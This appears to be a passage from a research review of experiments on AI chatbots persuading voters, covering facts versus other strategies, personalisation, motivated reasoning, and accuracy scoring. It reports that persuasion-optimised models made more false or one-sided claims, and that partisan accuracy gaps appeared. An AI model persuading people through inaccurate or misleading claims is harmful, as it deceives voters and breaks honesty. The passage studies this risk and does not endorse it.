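The experiments therefore show that specific, reasoned argument persuades much better than vague metaphor, but not how much of the difference is due to the facts themselves. They also don't fairly compare facts with storytelling, because a good story needs particular people and events, and the AI was told to keep things general. To isolate the effect of facts, a researcher could let the AI reason freely from values and common knowledge, but without specific information about the candidates. The team called for prompts that remove one strategy at a time more cleanly.

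### Asking for more facts

In a companion study in *Science*, "The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI", Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, including Rand and Lin, had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, and the team measured persuasion against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

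The team randomly gave the AI one of eight prompts. In the basic prompt, they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. In others, they recommended an approach, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or "deep canvassing", a method canvassers developed for reducing prejudice. The most effective prompt was to provide facts and evidence. Compared with the basic prompt, it moved people 2.3 points further (interval 1.8 to 2.8), and the next best prompt moved them 1.4 points further.

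This comparison of prompts is a better test of facts against psychological techniques than the no-facts condition, because every version let the AI reason freely and try to persuade. It also avoids the objection that confusing restrictions made the AI perform badly. However, the prompt to use facts beat the next best prompt by only about one point, much less than the 6 to 8 points the AI lost in Canada and Poland when it was told not to use facts. One would expect that difference if the other prompts also left the AI free to use facts, and if the no-facts instructions removed more than facts.

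The 2026 contest with elite debaters is consistent with this explanation, because the AI lost its advantage over coached debaters once it had to match their message length and speed. But shorter messages leave less room for everything, not only factual claims, so this result doesn't show that facts did the persuading either. The petition experiments also suggested that whatever changes people's views may not change what they do.

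### Personalisation

One of the referees had found the original paper unsurprising, saying that decades of research had already shown the benefits of fitting a message to its recipient. In reply, Rand pointed to the non-personalised condition, in which the AI received neither the participant's survey answers nor their written reasons. It could briefly acknowledge what the participant had typed, but then had to return to general arguments for its candidate. The gap between arms was still 8.4 points.

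This result would be weak on its own because of the wide interval, but larger experiments also found little benefit from personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues tested several ways of giving models information about participants, including their initial attitudes, their reasons, and details such as age and party. On average, personalisation added 0.4 points (interval 0.2 to 0.6) to an effect of 8.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reported two studies on controversial US issues, in which neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

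The finding on interaction seems to conflict with another result in the Science study, where a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. With GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%. The conversations averaged nine minutes, so the AI could present far more material than fits into 200 words, which may explain the advantage. If so, conversation helps mostly because people stay for more of the argument, and less because the AI adapts to each voter, but neither study settles this.

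Campaigns may therefore gain little from giving a chatbot detailed data on individual voters. Personalisation could still matter more in US presidential elections, where it was associated with larger shifts and where the Nature study did not test removing it.

### The challenge to theories of motivated reasoning

According to theories of politically motivated reasoning, people judge political evidence by whether it suits their side. Rand argued in his reply to the referees that the results are "clearly inconsistent" with what these theories predict. His argument can be set out as follows:

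1. If political loyalties blind people to unwelcome facts, such facts should have little effect on their attitudes.
2. The AI changed the preferences of opposing voters, to whom its case was unwelcome.
3. Much of this change was due to facts, because it shrank when the AI could not use them.
4. Therefore unwelcome facts do change political attitudes, and the prediction is false.

A defender of the theories could question each premise. On the first, a theory of biased judgement need only predict that people give unwelcome facts too little weight, not that they ignore them. In Canada and Poland, about nine in ten opposing voters did not switch to the AI's candidate, which is compatible with a great deal of bias. To measure the bias, one would need to know how far people with no loyalty to either side would have moved on the same evidence. The candidates' own supporters cannot serve as the comparison,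 because many had little room left to move.

The setting may have kept party loyalties from influencing voters' reactions. The AI was courteous, and the researchers had introduced it as neutral. Voters might have resisted the same facts more if they had heard them from a rival party's canvasser.

As described above, the third premise is weakened because the no-facts instructions also removed reasoning. It also rests entirely on the Canadian and Polish experiments. In the US experiment, the only evidence for it is the lasso correlation. Many voters feel strongly about Harris and Trump, and the AI had its smallest effects in that experiment.

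These replies defend a moderate version of the theory but not a strong one. If partisans were closed to unwelcome arguments, opposing voters would not have moved, but in all three countries they moved more than anyone else. A version that lets partisans discount unwelcome arguments by any amount is hard to refute with this kind of experiment. One could test it by giving the same evidence about the same candidates to partisans and to people in another country who have no stake in the election, then comparing how far each group moved.

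### More claims, less accuracy

In these findings, "facts" means factual claims, some of which were false. In the Science study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to make models more persuasive by training a second model to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At each turn, the AI drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the participant's opinion most. For two of Meta's Llama models, this added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3.

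Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that this training and the better prompts both worked by making more use of the models' ability to retrieve and deploy information, although nothing in the training procedure favoured facts as such. They also conclude that the same methods made the models' claims less accurate. In Vargiu and Nai's summary, the models that gave the most information were the most convincing and also made the most errors. A version that combined all the methods could move people by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 points if they had initially disagreed.

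This makes it unlikely that people were persuaded because the claims were true. They had a few minutes, and most could not have known whether a given figure was correct. A specific claim that sounds relevant may persuade whether or not it is true, and a model prompted to produce more of these claims may run out of well-supported ones. In a news release republished by The Good Men Project, Rand said that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

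## How accurate the claims were and why the two sides differed

Most of the AI's claims were accurate, but in all three countries the AI arguing for the right-wing candidate was less accurate than the AI arguing for his opponent. The gap was wide in the United States and narrow in Canada and Poland. The researchers had not asked for this difference. In the US experiment, they told the models to be fact-based and did not try to get around the models' built-in safeguards. They had not planned the accuracy analyses in advance, so Rand described these to the referees as post hoc and less certain than the main results.

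### What the accuracy score measures

The accuracy score runs from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). A second AI model, Perplexity's Sonar Huge, searched the web, rated each message and wrote a short explanation. Lin and colleagues reproduce some of these explanations beside extracts from the messages.

In one extract, the pro-Harris AI told a voter that Harris supported Medicare for All, a plan for universal public health insurance. The message scored 25 for accuracy because Harris had moved away from that policy by her 2024 campaign. In another, the pro-Trump AI used a worked example to explain a proposed 25% minimum tax on the income and unrealised gains of households worth more than $100 million. That message scored 95. A human fact-checker would probably have reached similar verdicts.

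Other scores are harder to interpret. The pro-Trump AI scored 25 for citing economic growth as evidence of Trump's competence. The growth was real, but the objection was that Trump didn't deserve the credit because much of it continued a trend from the Obama years. A message praising Harris's transparency and another praising Trump's integrity both scored 0. The explanation for the Harris score was that the message was subjective and "difficult to assess", which is a reason to leave it unscored rather than give it the lowest score. But a different message, which praised Harris's integrity and honesty and included some polling figures, scored 100. When the pro-Trump AI told the story of a named Las Vegas mother whose son had benefited from a school voucher, the explanation criticised the story as one-sided but did not address whether the woman existed.

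The score therefore mixes truth with balance and objectivity. One referee asked whether a claim that Trump had managed the COVID response well would be a factual claim. Rand replied that the AI's claims about character rested on factual claims that were inaccurate, "or at least could be interpreted as such". It remains unclear how much of a low score reflects false statements rather than one-sided praise.

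### The size of the gap

The table shows how much lower the AI for the right-wing candidate scored, with 95% confidence intervals where available.

| Messages compared | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|
| US, all messages | 22.5 |
| US, first replies | 34.6 [32.8, 36.3] |
| US, first replies by 12 other models | 48.7 [44.9, 52.5] |
| Canada, baseline condition, GPT only | 2.9 [1.1, 4.6] |
| Canada, average of baseline and no-facts conditions | 4.7 [3.7, 5.8] |
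| Poland, baseline condition | 6.3 [5.0, 7.6] |

On the Massachusetts ballot measure, the accuracy scores of the AIs arguing for yes and for no differed by only about 1 point, which was not statistically significant. The median score was 90.

The US gap narrowed as the conversation went on. The team fitted a straight line to the scores, which gives

accuracy gap = 34.6 − 8.7 × *t*

where *t* is 0 for the AI's first reply and 3 for its last. By the last message the gap was about 8.5 points. Almost all of the change came from the pro-Trump AI, which rose from about 53 to 83 on the fitted line, while the pro-Harris AI rose only from 88 to 92. The first-reply gap was also wider in conversations about character (about 38 points) than in those about policy (about 31).

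To test whether the gap was specific to their own system, the researchers had 12 other models write a first reply to the opening lines of each of 400 US participants. These included models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and two Chinese developers. The pro-Trump replies scored lower for every model. The gap averaged 49 points, compared with 35 for first replies in the experiment. The experiment's 22.5-point gap covers whole conversations, so it is not directly comparable.

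The 12 models were also less accurate overall than the experimental system, whose first replies averaged 66. Their averages ranged from 38 for a version of Llama to 62 for Qwen. GPT-4o without web search averaged 54, so adding search may have improved its accuracy by about 12 points. However, the experimental system searched the web with Perplexity's models, and another Perplexity model did the scoring, so some of the system's advantage could come from both using the same pages.

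### Whether the scorer was biased

The rerun shows that the gap does not depend on which model writes the messages. Because Sonar Huge also scored the replies of the 12 other models, the rerun cannot show whether the gap depends on which model scores them. The researchers offer two validations to address that question.

The first comparison uses 207 news links that a Facebook algorithm had flagged for fact-checking and three professional fact-checkers had already rated for an earlier study. A Perplexity model's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the average of the fact-checkers' ratings, while the fact-checkers' correlation with one another was 0.62. Comparing these two figures favors the model somewhat, because an average of three people's ratings is less noisy than any one person's. The model's average correlation with the individual fact-checkers was 0.69, still slightly higher than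 the fact-checkers' correlation with one another.

On the 114 links where the fact-checkers were unanimous, the model would rate a true article higher than one of the others 97% of the time. On the 93 links where the fact-checkers disagreed, this fell to 79%. A message about a politician's integrity is probably more like the disputed articles.

The validation has other limits. It used articles, whereas the experiment produced conversational messages that mixed facts with praise, and it used a different Perplexity model, Sonar Pro. A high correlation also does not rule out political bias. A scorer that deducted ten points from every article favourable to conservatives could still rank most articles in nearly the right order and correlate well with the fact-checkers.

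The second validation addresses political bias more directly. On a six-point scale, 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans rated how far they agreed with the model's evaluations of 80 AI statements from the US experiment. About 20 people rated each evaluation. Average agreement was 4.37 overall and above the midpoint for all 80 statements, though only just for one, at 3.63.

Lin and colleagues conclude that biased scoring cannot explain away the accuracy gap. That conclusion is too strong, because the raters had already seen the model's verdict and a confident explanation. Agreeing with an explanation is easier than scoring a statement independently, and few raters would have looked up the facts themselves. An average across both parties can also hide strong agreement among Democrats and mild disagreement among Republicans. A better test would have asked people to score the statements without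 seeing the model's evaluation.

The narrowing of the US gap is better evidence against a simple bias. If the scorer had deducted a fixed amount from anything favourable to Trump, the gap would have stayed the same throughout the conversation. It fell to about 8.5 points, so a fixed deduction can explain at most that much of the gap. The scorer might still have scored general praise of Trump lower than general praise of Harris, and first replies may have contained more such praise.

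The Canadian no-facts condition gives some support to this second possibility. Across all three models, the gap between the pro-Poilievre and pro-Carney AIs was about 2 points in the baseline condition and about 7 when the AI was told to avoid facts. If the gap came only from false factual claims, it should have shrunk when the AI made fewer of them. The AI may have made sweeping false statements instead, but it seems at least as likely that the scorer treated vague praise of the two candidates differently. In Poland, however, the no-facts instructions did not significantly change the gap, which was widest, at almost 12 points, when the AI did not tailor its messages.

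### Possible explanations

One explanation is that the models learned from text in which right-leaning material was less accurate. Language models are trained on large amounts of web text, and Mosleh and colleagues reported in 2024 that conservatives on social media shared more links to low-quality news sites than liberals did. Vargiu and Nai similarly write in their commentary that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models "know".

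The rerun fits this explanation, since models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. The smaller first-reply gap in the experimental system also fits, since that system could look things up instead of relying on what it had learned. But a general problem with right-leaning text should also have produced a large gap in Canada, and it did not. The explanation could still hold if the problem lies mainly in text about American politics. No one has traced the inaccurate claims to particular training material, so this remains a conjecture.

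The gap may also reflect the candidates themselves. An advocate for a politician who often makes false claims will tend to repeat some of them, and an advocate for a politician with an awkward record may misdescribe it. For instance, the pro-Trump AI suggested to one voter that Trump's policies could help businesses develop cleaner technologies. The message scored 20 because his administration had rolled back more than 100 environmental regulations and withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement. Similarly, the pro-Harris AI lost points for calling Harris consistent on issues where she had changed her position.

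This explanation fits the differences between the experiments best. It allows for a large gap between Harris and Trump, small gaps between other pairs of candidates, no gap on a ballot question with no candidate, and a wider gap in conversations about character. However, it is easy to fit such an explanation after the fact, because nobody measured in advance how hard each candidate was to defend accurately. Researchers could test it by having models argue for several right-wing and left-wing candidates whose own statements fact-checkers had already rated.

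The gap might also come from the web pages the scorer found. If its search returned more criticism of Trump than of Harris, those pages would contradict one-sided praise of Trump more than similar praise of Harris. The explanation for the zero on Trump's integrity did cite "well-documented instances" of dishonesty in its sources. In the experiments in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), each AI fact-checker could use only certain web sources, and its accuracy depended partly on which ones. This doesn't show that sources distorted the scores in the election experiments. Scoring the same messages again with different sets of sources would show how much they contributed.

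These explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not show how much each contributed to the 22.5-point gap. The pro-Trump AI probably did make more false or misleading claims, given that the gap was large and appeared with every model. How many more is uncertain, because the score also penalised one-sidedness.

### Whether inaccuracy helped to persuade

The team's analysis of persuasion strategies found no association between the accuracy of claims and how far participants moved, though Rand acknowledged that this evidence is also only correlational. If false claims persuaded better than true ones, a campaign would have a reason to prefer an inaccurate chatbot.

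Rand gave the referees two further reasons to doubt that dishonesty makes an AI more persuasive. The pro-Trump AI was no more effective than the pro-Harris AI despite being much less accurate, and conversations about policy were more accurate and more persuasive than those about character. Neither comparison isolates the effect of accuracy. The two AIs argued for different candidates to different groups of opposing voters, so the pro-Trump AI might have been less effective still if it had kept to the truth. Rand said the pattern was similar in Canada, but there the slightly less accurate pro-Poilievre AI shifted its participants' views slightly more. Because the differences in accuracy were so small, the Canadian result is little evidence either way.

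In Science News, Rand said that it is "not like lies are more compelling than truth", and attributed the inaccuracy to models running out of good facts. This fits the companion study in Science, where the accuracy of GPT-4o's claims fell from roughly 80% to 60% when the prompt asked for facts. But the drop does not show whether the false claims increased persuasion, reduced it or had no effect.

Experiments outside politics give better evidence on whether true claims are easier to argue for. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss some of them with an AI that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. They found only limited evidence that true answers were easier to argue for, and only among people who were already very confident in their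 own answer. When participants never learned whether the AI had been right, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and one that was always right 38% of the time. When they got feedback after each conversation, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time and the one that was always right 67% of the time.

Nobody told voters in the election experiments during the chat which claims were false. The results of Jones and colleagues for people in that situation suggest that false claims would have made the AI only slightly less persuasive. This may not hold for political claims, though, because voters have often heard the other side's answer to them, while few people already have a view on a physics puzzle.

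A direct test would randomly assign true or false claims about the same candidate. An anonymous referee proposed adding or removing misinformation, which the researchers left for future work. Adding misinformation before a real election would mean deliberately deceiving voters, so a study with fictional candidates would be easier to justify.

Even perfect accuracy would not make the AI a fair source, because it could still mislead by omission, as Rand warned. The accuracy score only sometimes reflects such omissions. The pro-Trump AI scored 75 when it told a voter that Trump had promised to protect Social Security and Medicare, partly because it had omitted his earlier openness to cuts. But the message on the minimum tax still scored 95, despite criticism in the explanation that it was biased and emphasised the drawbacks. A campaign's chatbot could therefore score high on accuracy and still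 mislead voters.

### Newer models

All of these scores come from models of 2024 and early 2025, which developers have since replaced, so they do not show how accurate a campaign chatbot would be now. More recent studies have measured other things, such as persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 on 6,157 people in November 2025. The models argued against each participant's view on the minimum wage or on college tuition for illegal immigrants. Compared with a placebo, they changed the share of people supporting the policy by 12 to 19 percentage points.

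Chen and colleagues measured how persuasive the models were, not how accurate their claims were, and the models argued about policies rather than candidates. But one finding bears on Rand's account of why models become inaccurate. Instructions to rely on information made Claude somewhat more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. If some newer models persuade better without using as many facts, a campaign that wants the most persuasive chatbot may have less reason to push it towards poorly supported claims.

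Shortly before the 2026 US midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. Those chatbots were answering voters' questions, but a model instructed to argue for one side could be more or less accurate. Researchers could test whether the partisan gap remains by giving the 400 opening messages to current models, though they would need a scorer that separates false claims from one-sided ones.
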